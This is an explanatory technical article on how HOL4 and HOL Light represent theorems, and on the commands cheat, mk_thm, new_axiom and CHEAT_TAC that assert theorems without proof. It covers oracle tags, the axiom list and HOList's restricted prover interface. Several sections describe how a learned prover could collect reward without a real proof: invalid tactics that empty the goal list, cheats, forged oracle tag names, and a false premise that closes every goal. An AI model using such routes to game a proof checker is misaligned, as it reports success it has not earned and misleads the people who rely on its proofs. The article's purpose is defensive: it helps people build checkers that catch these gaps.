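# Unproved theorems in HOL4 and HOL Light machine-learning environments: cheat, mk_thm and new_axiom

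## What a theorem is in HOL4 and HOL Light, and what a learned prover is rewarded for

HOL4 and HOL Light are proof assistants, programs in which a user states a claim in a formal language and builds a proof that the computer checks. Both descend from the HOL system that Mike Gordon wrote in the 1980s, and both implement higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions or all sets as well as about all individual objects. HOL4 runs inside the programming language Standard ML, and HOL Light runs inside OCaml. *HOL Light*, an overview by the system's author, John Harrison, describes the system's use at Intel to verify floating-point algorithms. The Flyspeck project relied on HOL Light for a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of equal spheres. Since the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers have built environments on the two systems in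 which a program learns to find proofs.

Proof assistants are attractive for training provers because they check proofs mechanically, so no human has to mark the work. This only helps if what the environment counts as a success is really a proof. HOL4 and HOL Light both have commands, usually `cheat`, `mk_thm` and `new_axiom`, that create a theorem without a proof. Less obviously, a search program can record a success without producing any theorem. Both problems depend on how these systems define a theorem.

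### Theorems as a protected data type

In HOL4 and HOL Light, a theorem is a value of a data type called `thm`, much as 4 is a value of the type of integers. Each theorem has a list of hypotheses A and a conclusion c, written A ⊢ c, which means that c holds whenever everything in A holds. Ordinary code cannot build a `thm` directly. This design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a theorem prover that Robin Milner and research assistants developed in the 1970s. According to the HOL documentation, Milner's idea was to make the primitive rules of inference the constructors of an abstract type of theorems. A user can write any program, but any `thm` it returns must come from those constructors. The small part of the system that contains them is the kernel.

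*HOLIST* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced a learning environment built on HOL Light, puts HOL Light's kernel at about 400 lines of OCaml. Ten functions implement the primitive rules. For example, `REFL` takes a term t and returns ⊢ t = t, and `TRANS` takes the theorems Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u and returns Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u. In the kernel's source file, *fusion.ml* (2012), `TRANS` first checks that both inputs are equations and that the right side of the first matches the left side of the second, up to the names of bound variables. If the check fails, it raises an exception instead of returning a theorem. Code outside the kernel can split a theorem into its hypotheses and conclusion but cannot construct one directly.

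HOL Light adds three axioms to the ten rules. The axiom of infinity provides a type with infinitely many members. The axiom of choice supplies an operator that picks an object satisfying a given property, if one exists. The axiom of extensionality, in the form (λx. t x) = t, equates a function t with the function that maps each x to t x. HOL Light also has two principles of definition, one for new constants and one for new types, with side conditions that keep them from introducing a contradiction. The kernel also exports `new_axiom`, which turns any formula into a theorem (a `thm`). HOL Light uses it to introduce the three axioms, although Harrison writes that the rules and definitions are the only ways to create a `thm`.

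`ASSUME`, one of the ten rules, takes any formula p and returns the theorem p ⊢ p. Harrison and Lee (2025), in *HOL Light Tutorial*, apply it to 2 + 2 = 5 and get 2 + 2 = 5 ⊢ 2 + 2 = 5. This theorem is valid, since it means only that the formula follows from itself. But a program that ignored the hypotheses would accept it as a proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

### Goals, tactics and justification functions

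Most people prove a theorem by working backwards from the statement they want, rather than forwards from `REFL` and `TRANS`. They write the statement as a goal, which is a pair of a list of assumptions and a conclusion. A goal is plain data, so anyone can write one down, whether it is true or false. For example, `([], 1 = 2)` is a well-formed goal.

A goal's assumptions, which its proof may use, are easy to confuse with a theorem's hypotheses, which the theorem depends on. A theorem A′ ⊢ c achieves the goal (A, c) if every hypothesis in A′ is also in A. The theorem may depend on fewer assumptions than the goal allows, but if it depends on even one formula outside A, it is not the theorem the user wanted.

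A tactic is a function that takes a goal and returns two things, a list of subgoals and a justification function. The justification function (HOL4 papers also say "validation function") takes a list of theorems, one for each subgoal, and returns a theorem for the original goal. Buiras and Palmskog, in *Interactive Theorem Proving and Program Verification*, a set of lecture slides on HOL4, work through a proof that A ∧ B and B ∧ A are equivalent. Midway through it they reach the goal ([A, B], B ∧ A), and two tactics finish it:

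1. `CONJ_TAC` splits the conjunction. It returns the subgoals ([A, B], B) and ([A, B], A), together with a justification function that waits for two theorems and joins them with the rule `CONJ`, which takes Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q to Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ p ∧ q. At this point there is no theorem.
2. `ACCEPT_TAC`, with the theorem B ⊢ B as its argument, closes the first subgoal. It returns an empty list of subgoals and a justification function that, when applied to the empty list, returns B ⊢ B. A second use of the tactic, with A ⊢ A, closes the other subgoal in the same way.

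The system then runs the justification functions in reverse order. Those from the second step yield B ⊢ B and A ⊢ A, and the one from `CONJ_TAC` combines them into A, B ⊢ B ∧ A, which achieves the goal. The kernel does all of its inference at this stage, after the search has left no subgoals.

### An empty subgoal list is not yet a theorem

OCaml's type system requires only that a tactic return a list of goals and a function from lists of theorems to theorems. It would accept a tactic that returns an empty list for every goal, along with a justification function that always raises an exception. Such a tactic does not threaten the kernel, because it never produces a false theorem. But to anyone who checks only the subgoals, it appears to prove every goal in one step.

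The HOL manual has a milder example that uses an everyday tactic, `REWRITE_TAC`, which rewrites a goal using equations. The goal is 1 = 2, with no assumptions, and the user gives the tactic the theorem 1 = 2 ⊢ 1 = 2 from `ASSUME`. Rewriting 1 to 2 turns the goal into 2 = 2, which is trivially true, so no subgoals remain. Under `expandf`, a HOL4 command that applies a tactic without further checks, the system prints "goal proved" and then a theorem with the conclusion 1 = 2 and a single dot to the left of the turnstile, which stands for a hypothesis. The justification function has returned a sound theorem, 1 = 2 ⊢ 1 = 2, but this theorem does not achieve the goal because it has a hypothesis that the goal lacks.

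This use of `REWRITE_TAC` is invalid. Suppose a tactic t, applied to a goal g, returns the subgoals g₁, …, gₙ and the justification function j. The application is valid if, for any theorems th₁, …, thₙ that achieve g₁, …, gₙ, j[th₁, …, thₙ] is a theorem that achieves g. When n = 0, this means that j[] returns a theorem that achieves g. Validity is a property of a particular application, so the same tactic may be valid with other arguments or on another goal.

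### The VALID check, and its absence from prove

Both systems include a function, `VALID`, that tests for this. The subgoals are still unproved when the test runs, so there are no theorems to give the justification function. According to HOL Light's *VALID.doc* (2023), HOL Light makes stand-ins with the function `mk_fthm`. It returns a theorem with whatever hypotheses and conclusion the caller asks for, plus one extra hypothesis, `_FALSITY_`, which is equivalent to "false". The stand-ins are legitimate theorems because anything follows from a falsehood. The example in HOL Light's *mk_fthm.doc* (2012) is `_FALSITY_` ⊢ 1 = 2. `VALID` applies the justification function to the stand-ins and compares the result with the goal.

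For the `CONJ_TAC` step above, the stand-ins are `_FALSITY_`, A, B ⊢ B and `_FALSITY_`, A, B ⊢ A. The justification function joins them into `_FALSITY_`, A, B ⊢ B ∧ A, which matches the goal apart from the dummy hypothesis, so the step succeeds. The 1 = 2 step has no subgoals, so it needs no stand-ins. Its justification function returns 1 = 2 ⊢ 1 = 2, but the goal has no assumption 1 = 2, so `VALID` raises an exception. HOL's *VALID* page gives the same criterion for HOL4: the justification must create a theorem A ⊢ g in which A is a subset of the goal's assumptions. The dummy hypothesis could in principle interfere with a tactic, though the HOL Light documentation adds that "this never seems to happen".

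Interactive sessions run this check automatically, because HOL Light's command for taking a step, `e`, wraps each tactic in `VALID`, as does HOL4's `expand`. HOL's *expand* page shows the 1 = 2 trick failing there with the message "Invalid tactic". Harrison and Lee provoke the same error with a true formula. Partway through a proof about real numbers, they rewrite with an assumed formula, that 0 < x holds exactly when x ≤ 0 fails. HOL Light could prove this formula at once, but in this session it is neither a proved theorem nor among the goal's assumptions. `VALID` checks which formulas a theorem depends on, not whether they are true. It also doesn't catch unproved assertions, because when a tactic closes a goal with a theorem from `mk_thm`, the justification function returns exactly the theorem that the goal calls for.

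Proof scripts in files mostly use another function, `prove`, which takes a statement and a tactic. If subgoals remain, `prove` fails and lists them. Otherwise, it returns a theorem A ⊢ tm whose conclusion, tm, is the given statement. HOL Light's *prove.doc* (2023) warns that the hypotheses A may be non-empty if the tactic is invalid, since `prove` "has no inbuilt validity-checking". HOL's *prove* page carries the same warning for HOL4, and HOL's *TAC_PROOF* page extends it to goals that start with assumptions, where the theorem may have hypotheses that the goal did not. The caller therefore has to compare the theorem's hypotheses with the goal's assumptions. A person will usually notice an extra hypothesis, but a program has to check for it explicitly.

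### What the learner sees

Proving with goals and tactics fits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with almost no adjustment. The state is a goal, and the action is a tactic with its arguments, typically library theorems. The proof assistant returns either a failure or a list of new goals, and the prover is rewarded when it closes the original goal. In HOList, the environment of Bansal and colleagues, a neural prover called DeepHOL ranks the possible tactics, chooses premises for them, and expands goals breadth-first. The search program keeps a graph of goals and tactic applications. An application that returns an empty list closes its goal, and the program traces this back towards the root, which is the original goal. When the root closes, the program stops searching and records a proof. Training examples pair a goal with a tactic and arguments that led to a successful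 proof, so the network learns to imitate whatever closes goals.

*TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2018) describes a HOL4 prover that learns from human proofs instead of from reward, but its search has the same structure. A goal counts as solved at stage 0 if some tactic has returned an empty list for it, and at stage n + 1 if some tactic has returned a list of goals that were all solved by stage n. This definition refers to tactics and lists of goals, but to nothing of type `thm`. Gauthier and colleagues say they leave validation functions out of their description of the search because those functions matter only for checking the final proof.

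This is a reasonable description of search. If every tactic application in the tree is valid, induction from the leaves upwards shows that the justification functions will compose into a theorem that achieves the original goal. A single invalid application breaks the induction, but every branch still ends in an empty list. The environment can then count the goal as closed and give the reward even though the kernel has not produced the theorem and perhaps never could.

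For a human user this gap is mostly a nuisance, because the user makes the slip by accident and `e` catches it immediately. A learned prover tries far more combinations of tactic and argument than a person would, and training reinforces whichever ones empty the goal list, so it would strongly reinforce an invalid step that worked on many goals. An environment that calls tactics directly instead of through `e` also loses the automatic `VALID` check unless its builders restore it. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged the general problem that proof search in HOList runs outside OCaml, so the correctness of the proofs it finds depends on the search code and the interface as well as the kernel. They therefore wrote a separate checker that compiles each finished proof into OCaml code and loads it into HOL Light, where the kernel has to construct the theorem.

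## Asserting a theorem without proof, and the record each system keeps

The kernel normally constructs a theorem only through inference steps. But some commands create a theorem without a proof, and the manuals document them because they have ordinary uses. A user in the middle of a large proof may want to postpone a tedious lemma, and a developer may want HOL4 to accept answers from a faster outside program.

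Unproved assertions are part of normal work, and anyone who has to accept or reject a proof needs a way to find them. HOL4 labels every theorem with the unproved sources it depends on. HOL Light keeps one list of axioms for the whole session, which is simpler but less informative.

### Four ways to assert a theorem in HOL4

`mk_oracle_thm` is HOL4's most general command for asserting a theorem without proof. Its type is `string -> term list * term -> thm`, where a `term` is any expression of the logic, including a formula. The caller supplies a name, a list of hypotheses A and a conclusion c, and HOL4 returns the theorem A ⊢ c with the name attached as an oracle tag. HOL4 checks only that the hypotheses and conclusion are formulas and that the name is acceptable.

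An oracle here is an outside tool that gives answers without justifying them. According to HOL4's `mk_oracle_thm` page, such tools can establish results that HOL4 could in principle derive itself, but supplying a HOL proof for each one would be a burden. When a tool gives some evidence for its answer, HOL4 developers usually translate that evidence into a HOL proof and run it through the kernel. They use `mk_oracle_thm` when they decide to trust the tool's answer instead.

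*The HOL-4 Trust Story* (2010), by Konrad Slind, one of HOL4's developers, describes how Gordon and a colleague, Amjad, connected HOL4 to a package for binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent Boolean formulas. Their code builds a diagram alongside each formula. If the diagram reduces to "true", HOL4 accepts the formula as a tagged theorem. A bug in the package could therefore produce a false theorem, and Slind grants that this weakens trust. But the package is heavily used and has few known bugs, and the tag shows which theorems depend on it.

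The second command, `mk_thm`, is `mk_oracle_thm` with the name fixed as `MK_THM`. Its type is `term list * term -> thm`, so the caller supplies only hypotheses and a conclusion. HOL4's *mk_thm* page suggests it for experiments and temporary gaps, but advises against using it in important proofs. The page also warns that "obviously sound" assertions can easily lead to a contradiction. For example, HOL4 cuts off subtraction on the natural numbers at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. Asserting that (m − n) + n = m for all m and n therefore implies that 1 = 0, as the case m = 0, n = 1 shows.

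`cheat` does the same job inside a goal-directed proof. This tactic always returns an empty list of subgoals and obtains the theorem from `mk_oracle_thm`, with the tag `cheat`. According to HOL4's *cheat* page, the intended use is to cheat on a difficult lemma, find out whether the main theorem follows from it, and then go back and prove the lemma. *Basic Definitions*, a set of HOL4 lecture slides by Tuerk, Buiras and colleagues, also recommends it for skipping long, dull cases and for trying out different versions of an invariant (a property that a program preserves as it runs). The slides also say that users should remove their cheats at a reasonable pace, and that HOL4 warns about any that remain.

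`cheat` never fails. A search program that could use it would close every goal in one step, including false ones, and the learner would soon choose no other tactic. The `VALID` check would not prevent this, just as it does not help with `mk_thm`.

The fourth command, `new_axiom`, has the type `string * term -> thm`. It takes a name and a formula, returns the formula as a theorem without hypotheses, and stores it under that name in the current theory, which is a named collection of definitions and theorems that HOL4 can save to disk. An axiom is therefore meant to be permanent, unlike a cheat. HOL4's *new_axiom* page gives one legitimate reason to add an axiom, which is that some objects, such as higher transfinite ordinals, cannot be modelled in the basic logic. Definitions are enough for most of mathematics, and they cannot introduce a contradiction. The page's example of an axiom is ∀x.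 x = 1, stored under the name "untrue".

Tuerk and colleagues describe oracles as families of axioms. An axiom is one formula that the user has chosen and can read, while an oracle stands for every formula that a tool might return. HOL4 records the two separately. Its listing of kernel functions, *Structure FinalThm*, includes `mk_axiom_thm` for axioms, alongside `mk_thm` and `mk_oracle_thm`. According to HOL4's *current_axioms* page, `current_axioms()` returns the axioms of the theory under construction, or an empty list if there are none.

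Several of these help pages date from older HOL4 releases, but the commands appear to be stable. The release notes for Trindemossen-2 (HOL4, 2025) list no changes to them or to the tags.

### How a tag passes from one theorem to the next

The documentation for `mk_thm` demonstrates it on F, the constant for falsehood. The call `mk_thm([],F)` asserts F with no hypotheses, and HOL4 prints the result as `|- F`, just as it would print a theorem with a proof. When the user sets the flag `show_tags` to true, the same theorem prints as:

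```
[oracles: MK_THM] [axioms: ] [] |- F
```

The first pair of brackets lists the oracles the theorem depends on. The second lists axioms added with `new_axiom`, and is empty here because `mk_thm` counts as an oracle. The third lists the hypotheses.

According to HOL4's *show_tags* page, the flag is off when HOL4 starts, so by default the printed form of a cheated theorem does not show that it was cheated. A program that checks theorems should use the function `Thm.tag`, which returns the tag whatever the display settings are. For the theorem above, HOL4's *tag* page gives the result as `TAG(["MK_THM"], [])`, where the first list contains the oracles and the second the axioms.

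Tags spread because HOL4 stores them inside the `thm` type, and each primitive rule has to combine the tags of its inputs. Slind gives the structure as `THM(tag, H, c)`, where H is the set of hypotheses and c is the conclusion. Slind's example is modus ponens, the rule that derives B from A ⇒ B and A. Given Γ ⊢ A ⇒ B with tag o₁ and Δ ⊢ A with tag o₂, the rule checks that the two occurrences of A match, then returns Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ B with a tag that contains everything in o₁ and o₂. Tactics and other derived procedures can only produce theorems by calling functions like this one, so they cannot drop a tag.

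The page on `mk_oracle_thm` shows how theorems inherit tags. It creates an oracle called `SimonSays` and uses it to assert ∀x. x, which means that every proposition is true. Specialising x to F gives ⊢ F, which also has the `SimonSays` tag, although the user derived it by an ordinary rule. A second oracle, `Serena`, asserts T, the constant for truth. Conjoining the two theorems gives ⊢ F ∧ T, with both names in its tag. HOL4 could have proved T immediately, but the `Serena` tag remains. A tag records where a theorem came from, so a tagged theorem may well be true and may even have an easy proof.

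HOL4 has no function that removes a tag from a theorem. An oracle's programmer can use `add_tag` to record further tools that contributed to an answer. According to HOL4's *add_tag* page, the function merges the new tag with the old one, so it cannot make a theorem look more trustworthy, only less.

The tag on a HOL4 theorem is not part of the formula the theorem states, so no rule of inference can rewrite it. Slind considers the alternative of marking a formula from within, using a constant that has no effect, with a definition such as Tag1 x = x. Such a mark is useful for some purposes, such as guiding a rewriting procedure. But anyone can remove it by rewriting with the definition, so its absence would not show that the formula had never had one.

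In the slides, Slind calls `mk_thm` "extremely useful", describes its effect on trust as "complete loss of trust", and points out that tags make it possible to monitor the loss. Other proof assistants have similar arrangements. In *trust stories*, a set of short statements by the developers of several systems, Paulson writes that Isabelle labels every use of an outside reasoner, and Kaufmann and Moore describe the "trust tags" that ACL2 requires from users who connect it to external tools.

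### Which tags a checker should permit

According to Slind, a theorem with an empty tag has a proof in the HOL logic that uses no oracle. A checker that accepted only such theorems would in practice reject nearly everything, because of the way HOL4 stores its library.

HOL4 saves finished theories to disk so that later sessions can load them without rerunning the proofs. To load a theorem, the kernel creates a `thm` from the contents of a file without performing any inference, so an attacker could edit the file between sessions to introduce a false theorem. In Slind's example, the altered file yields ⊢ T = F as soon as HOL4 reads it. HOL4 therefore tags every theorem it loads from disk with `DISK_THM`. Almost any interesting proof uses a library theorem, so almost any legitimately proved result inherits this tag.

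A user who wants a completely empty tag has to put all the necessary theories in order and run them in a single session, so that HOL4 never loads a theorem from a file. Slind recommends this in *trust stories* to people who want full assurance. It would be an expensive way to check each of the thousands of proofs that a learned prover finds. (The help pages on `tag` and `show_tags` both show library theorems with no oracle tag at all. Their sample output is probably older than the `DISK_THM` tag.)

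The sensible alternative is a list of permitted tags. The table covers five common tags, with meanings from Tuerk and colleagues, plus `MK_THM`. Its last column suggests how a checker that requires a real proof should treat each one.

| Tag | How the theorem got it | Permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| `DISK_THM` | HOL4 saved the theorem to disk and loaded it again | Yes, if the theory files come from a trusted build |
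| `HolSatLib` | MiniSat, an outside solver for propositional logic, supplied the result | Only if the checker is willing to trust MiniSat |
| `HolSmtLib` | An outside SMT solver, which also handles problems such as arithmetic, supplied the result | Only if the checker is willing to trust that solver |
| `fast_proof` | HOL4 skipped the proof in order to build a theory quickly | No |
| `cheat` | A user skipped the proof, for instance with the `cheat` tactic | No |
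| `MK_THM` | Someone called `mk_thm` | No |

A list of permitted tags is a much stronger check than a list of forbidden ones, because it rejects tags that its author didn't know about. `mk_oracle_thm` accepts almost any string as a name, so a checker that looked only for `cheat` and `MK_THM` would accept a theorem with the tag `SimonSays`.

HOL4 does not verify that the name in a theorem's tag belongs to the tool that produced it. Nothing in the documented conditions stops a user from calling `mk_oracle_thm "HolSatLib" ([],F)`, which would produce a false theorem with the same tag as a genuine answer from MiniSat. HOL4 does refuse the name `DISK_THM` in such a call, which protects the one tag that nearly every checker has to permit. A checker that also permits `HolSatLib` trusts both MiniSat and all the code that ran in the session. This may be acceptable when a prover can only choose from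 a fixed set of tactics, but it is risky when a model writes its own Standard ML.

The tag's second list, which names axioms, may not be preserved when a theory is saved to disk. The kernel function that loads theorems from disk, `disk_thm`, takes some dependency data, a single list of strings, and the terms that make up the theorem. The strings can carry the oracle names, so a cheat in a saved theory should still be visible when another session loads it, but the type has no obvious place for the names of axioms. The sample output for the tag function also suggests that these names are lost. It shows an empty axiom list for `NOT_FORALL_THM`, the law that turns "not all" into "some are not", even though this law requires classical logic, which HOL4 gets from its built-in axioms.

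An empty axiom list therefore does not prove that a theorem depends on no added axioms, at least if the theorem was loaded from disk or its proof used theorems that were. It is safer to inspect the axioms of every theory the proof builds on. `current_axioms()` is not enough for this, because it covers only the theory that is currently open.

### HOL Light's single list of axioms

Theorems in HOL Light have no tags. The kernel represents a theorem as only a list of hypotheses and a conclusion, and `equals_thm`, the function that compares two theorems, compares only those two parts. If one user proves ⊢ c and another asserts it, HOL Light treats the results as the same theorem. (According to a comment in the source, this is not so in a separate version that records proofs.) HOL Light instead keeps its record of unproved assertions in a list inside the kernel.

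HOL Light's `new_axiom` has the type `term -> thm`, so unlike the HOL4 command of the same name, it does not take a name as an argument. It checks that the term is a formula, builds a theorem with that formula as its conclusion and no hypotheses, adds the theorem to the front of the list of axioms, and returns it. The user can see the list at any time by calling `axioms()`. HOL Light's *axioms* page shows that an ordinary session has three entries, for infinity, choice and extensionality. Definitions do not appear there because HOL Light keeps them on a separate list and treats them as safe.

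HOL Light's *new_axiom* page includes a short derivation of a contradiction from a bad axiom:

1. The user asserts x = 1 and gets the theorem ⊢ x = 1. Here x is a free variable, which in a theorem stands for any value of its type, so the axiom means that every natural number equals 1.
2. The primitive rule `INST` substitutes a term for a variable. Putting 0 in place of x gives ⊢ 0 = 1.
3. `NUM_REDUCE_CONV`, a procedure for evaluating arithmetic, proves that the formula 0 = 1 is equal to F. `CONV_RULE` uses this equation to turn ⊢ 0 = 1 into ⊢ F.

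The second and third steps are sound, and HOL Light would perform the same steps on any theorem of that form. Once a session contains ⊢ F, every formula has a short proof, so a prover that searches the library for useful premises would need only ⊢ F.

HOL Light's other two commands for unproved assertions depend on `new_axiom`. `mk_thm` has the same type as in HOL4, `term list * term -> thm`, and HOL Light's *mk_thm* page describes the result as "an arbitrary theorem as an axiom". `new_axiom` only makes theorems without hypotheses, so `mk_thm` also needs some ordinary inference when the caller asks for hypotheses. The tactic `CHEAT_TAC`, the counterpart of HOL4's `cheat`, closes any goal by calling `mk_thm` and never fails. HOL Light's *CHEAT_TAC* page recommends it for "temporarily plugging boring parts of a proof", which is much the same as HOL4's advice.

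In HOL Light, `CHEAT_TAC`, `mk_thm` and `new_axiom` all add to the list of axioms, so a user who finds only the three standard axioms there knows that none of these functions has been called. A longer list can be hard to interpret. `CHEAT_TAC` asserts the goal it was applied to, which may be a fragment from deep inside a proof and look nothing like the theorem the user set out to prove. The kernel also doesn't check for duplicates, so using `CHEAT_TAC` twice on the same goal adds two identical axioms.

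HOL Light has no command for removing an axiom from its list. The kernel exports `axioms`, which reads the list, and `new_axiom`, which adds to it, but the variable that holds the list is private. An axiom therefore remains at least until the session ends. Harrison's installation guide describes how to save a running session to disk and restart from it later. Any axiom asserted before the save will also be in every session started from the saved copy.

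### Marking a theorem with a false hypothesis

HOL Light has one way to mark the theorem itself as unproved. The function `mk_fthm`, which makes the stand-in theorems that `VALID` uses, adds the hypothesis `_FALSITY_` to the theorem and leaves the list of axioms unchanged. HOL Light's *mk_fthm* page calls this the closest one can get to `mk_thm` without a new axiom that might compromise soundness.

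The extra hypothesis behaves rather like a HOL4 tag. When a rule combines theorems, it combines their hypotheses, so `_FALSITY_` passes to whatever the user derives from the stand-in. Unlike a tag, a hypothesis can be moved into the conclusion. From `_FALSITY_` ⊢ 1 = 2, a user can legitimately derive ⊢ `_FALSITY_` ⇒ 1 = 2, which has no hypotheses. This theorem is true but useless, because it only states that a falsehood implies 1 = 2. To get 1 = 2 on its own, the user would have to prove `_FALSITY_`, which is impossible in a consistent system.

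A cautious user could use `mk_fthm` to write a substitute for `CHEAT_TAC`, and the main theorem would then have `_FALSITY_` among its hypotheses until the gap was filled. To detect the gap, a person or program would have to compare the final hypotheses with the assumptions of the original goal, because neither `VALID` nor `prove` would reject `_FALSITY_`.

### One cheated lemma in both systems

The practical difference between the two records is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a user wants to prove that powers of 2 grow without limit, so that for every natural number n there is some m with n < 2ᵐ. The natural choice is m = n, which works if n < 2ⁿ for every n. This lemma is true and has a routine proof by induction, but the user would like to know whether it is enough before spending time on it. In HOL4, the two theorems could look like this, where `!` means "for all", `?` means "there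 exists" and `**` is the power operator:

```
val lemma = prove(``!n. n < 2 ** n``, cheat);

val main = prove(``!n. ?m. n < 2 ** m``,
  GEN_TAC >> EXISTS_TAC ``n:num`` >>
  ACCEPT_TAC (SPEC ``n:num`` lemma));
```

The proof of `main` has three steps. `GEN_TAC` fixes an arbitrary n, `EXISTS_TAC` offers n itself as the value of m, and `ACCEPT_TAC` closes the remaining goal, n < 2ⁿ, with the lemma. The HOL Light version is almost identical:

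```
let lemma = prove(`!n. n < 2 EXP n`, CHEAT_TAC);;

let main = prove(`!n. ?m. n < 2 EXP m`,
  GEN_TAC THEN EXISTS_TAC `n:num` THEN
  ACCEPT_TAC (SPEC `n:num` lemma));;
```

Both systems accept both theorems, and with the default settings neither prints anything beside `main` to suggest a gap. The user now inspects the results. In HOL4, with `show_tags` on, the main theorem appears as:

```
[oracles: cheat] [axioms: ] [] |- !n. ?m. n < 2 ** m
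```

The user never called `cheat` in the proof of `main`. The `cheat` tag came from the lemma, through the rules that `ACCEPT_TAC` and the other tactics invoke. If the proof had also used a library theorem, `main` would carry the `DISK_THM` tag too. A checker with a list of permitted tags would accept `DISK_THM` but reject the theorem because of `cheat`.

In HOL Light, `main` is ⊢ ∀n. ∃m. n < 2ᵐ. It has no hypotheses, and a theorem contains nothing besides its hypotheses and conclusion. `axioms()` returns four theorems instead of three, with the newest, ⊢ ∀n. n < 2ⁿ, first. The user can therefore see that the session contains this unproved assertion, but not that `main` depends on it.

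Suppose the user then proves an unrelated theorem, that n < n + 1 for every n, using an arithmetic procedure that doesn't need the lemma. HOL4 gives this theorem no `cheat` tag, so it passes while `main` fails. HOL Light doesn't distinguish the two, since each is a theorem without hypotheses in a session with four axioms. A strict checker would have to reject both, and one that ignored the fourth axiom would accept both.

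A theorem that existed before the fourth axiom was added cannot depend on it. A program can also call `axioms()` before and after each proof attempt to check whether that attempt added an axiom, but this does not show whether a later attempt used an axiom that was already there. The only thorough remedy is to rerun the proof in a new session without the assertion.

Once they have proved the lemma properly, HOL4 users also have to rerun the proof of `main` with the new lemma, because no function can remove the `cheat` tag from the old value of `main`. Everything in the session that did not depend on the cheat can stay as it was.

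HOL Light's record makes it easier than HOL4's to confirm that a session contains no added axioms or cheats. If `axioms()` returns only the three standard axioms, no theorem in the session depends on anything else asserted with `new_axiom`, `mk_thm` or `CHEAT_TAC`, so nobody has to inspect the theorems one by one or decide which tags to permit. HOL Light also has less need for a tag like `DISK_THM`, because by default it rebuilds its core theories from source each time it starts, which takes a few minutes.

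This suits a person who checks a finished development from a fresh start. It suits a learning environment less well, because one long-running process may handle thousands of proof attempts, and an assertion in any of them lengthens the list for every later attempt. If the environment itself calls `mk_thm`, as HOList does, the list has more than three entries even when the prover has done nothing wrong.

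## How HOList restricts a prover, and what its registration call lets in

HOList, which Google Research released in 2019, calls `mk_thm` thousands of times in ordinary use, but the neural network that searches for proofs cannot call it. Bansal and colleagues achieved this by splitting the system in two. A modified copy of HOL Light runs as a server, and a Python program called DeepHOL sends it requests over a network connection but sends no OCaml code.

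The split stops the network from calling `new_axiom` and similar functions, but the server is still unsafe because one request it accepts creates a theorem without a proof.

### Tactics as requests to a server

Jason Rute's *Communicating with the HOList proof assistant* documents the server for people outside Google. The server accepts three kinds of request. `ApplyTactic` applies a tactic to a goal, and `RegisterTheorem` makes a statement available as a premise for later tactics. `VerifyProof` belongs to an older proof checker that Google had stopped using by 2020. In Rute's example, the client sends the goal ∀x. x = x with the tactic `SIMP_TAC [ ]`, which simplifies a goal using an empty list of premises, and the server returns an empty list of subgoals.

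Each tactic request contains the whole goal, the tactic and a time limit, and the server keeps no record of a proof in progress. The search program can therefore take subgoals in any order, return to an earlier goal, or try several tactics on the same one, whereas HOL Light's interactive mode makes the user deal with subgoals in a fixed order. But the search program has to keep track of which goals belong to which proof. Answering questions about HOList on a public forum in 2020, Bansal's co-author Sarah Loos acknowledged that this design moves "a lot of soundness-critical code" out of the proof assistant.

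Registration stores a theorem on the server, so the client sends it once and then refers to it by a fingerprint, a number computed from the theorem's content. A typical tactic request reads `REWRITE_TAC [ THM 3261843337692443473 ]`, and the server looks the number up in its index. Sending every premise in full would make the requests very large. A tactic in DeepHOL's search may take up to 32 theorems as arguments, and HOList's formula format spells out the type of every variable and constant, so a goal averages about 500 tokens.

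### The benchmark and the training loop

The benchmark has 29,462 theorems in three groups, all from existing HOL Light libraries:

| Corpus | Contents | Theorems | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| core | Basic theorems that HOL Light needs in order to define the tactics | 2,320 | Training only |
| complex | Complex analysis and the mathematics leading up to it | 16,623 | Training, validation and testing |
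| flyspeck | Most of the lemmas from the proof of the Kepler conjecture | 10,519 | A separate test on unfamiliar material |

DeepHOL's network ranks 41 tactics and scores the available premises. Bansal and colleagues first trained it to imitate human proofs, then improved it by reinforcement learning. In each round, the latest version of the network attempted 2,000 theorems drawn at random from the training set. The work ran on 1,000 processor cores, with limits of 300 seconds and 100 explored goals per theorem and five seconds per tactic. Successful proofs became training examples for later rounds.

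Before training on a proof, the system shortened its lists of premises. It tried removing each tactic's arguments one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, and dropped any whose removal left the result unchanged. The network therefore learned from the premises the tactic needed and treated the dropped ones as negative examples. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but it would also efficiently single out a false premise if one ever got into the library, since a premise that closes every goal makes all the others unnecessary.

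The best version closed 38.9% of the 3,225 theorems in the validation set, or about 1,250. HOL Light's built-in first-order prover, `ASM_MESON_TAC`, closed 6.1% on its own, and the best network trained only on human proofs closed 32.65%. An earlier version of the loop also closed 752 theorems in a sample of 2,000 from flyspeck, which was not used in training. In January 2020 Christian Szegedy, another of HOList's developers, reported 49.98% on the validation set and 46.89% on the test set for a model that represented formulas as graphs. By October 2020 a later model had reached about 70%.

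### What the restricted interface keeps out

A person at HOL Light's toplevel can run any OCaml expression. The HOList server instead reads the tactic as a string and parses it with its own limited grammar. In 2020 Stanislas Polu, an outside researcher, tried to replay human proofs through the server. One proof used `CONV_TAC REAL_FIELD`, in which `REAL_FIELD` is an ordinary HOL Light procedure for real arithmetic. The server returned a parse error because it did not recognise that name in that position. Nor can the server run a string such as ``new_axiom `F` ``, because it is not a tactic and the server has no OCaml prompt to pass it to.

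DeepHOL narrows the choice further. Its network only selects a tactic from the fixed menu and theorems from the fixed library. It never writes a formula, so it cannot state a false lemma.

This protection also limits the proof steps DeepHOL can take. The earlier proof that powers of 2 grow without limit used `EXISTS_TAC` to offer n as the value of m, but DeepHOL cannot use that tactic because it takes a term as its argument. It would have to rely on something like `ASM_MESON_TAC`, which can find the value itself if the network supplies the right lemma. DeepHOL also cannot use forward reasoning to build small theorems during a proof, as human proofs do. Szegedy estimated that only about 60% of the human proofs could be replayed through the interface, though the prover may find different proofs of the other theorems. In October 2020 Markus Rabe, also one of the developers, named the constrained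 set of actions as one of HOList's two immediate bottlenecks.

Some of these limits are in DeepHOL, not the server. The server accepted requests in Polu's replays such as `X_GEN_TAC` with a variable written out in full. A researcher who connects a different agent directly to the server therefore gets a wider interface than the one Bansal and colleagues trained on.

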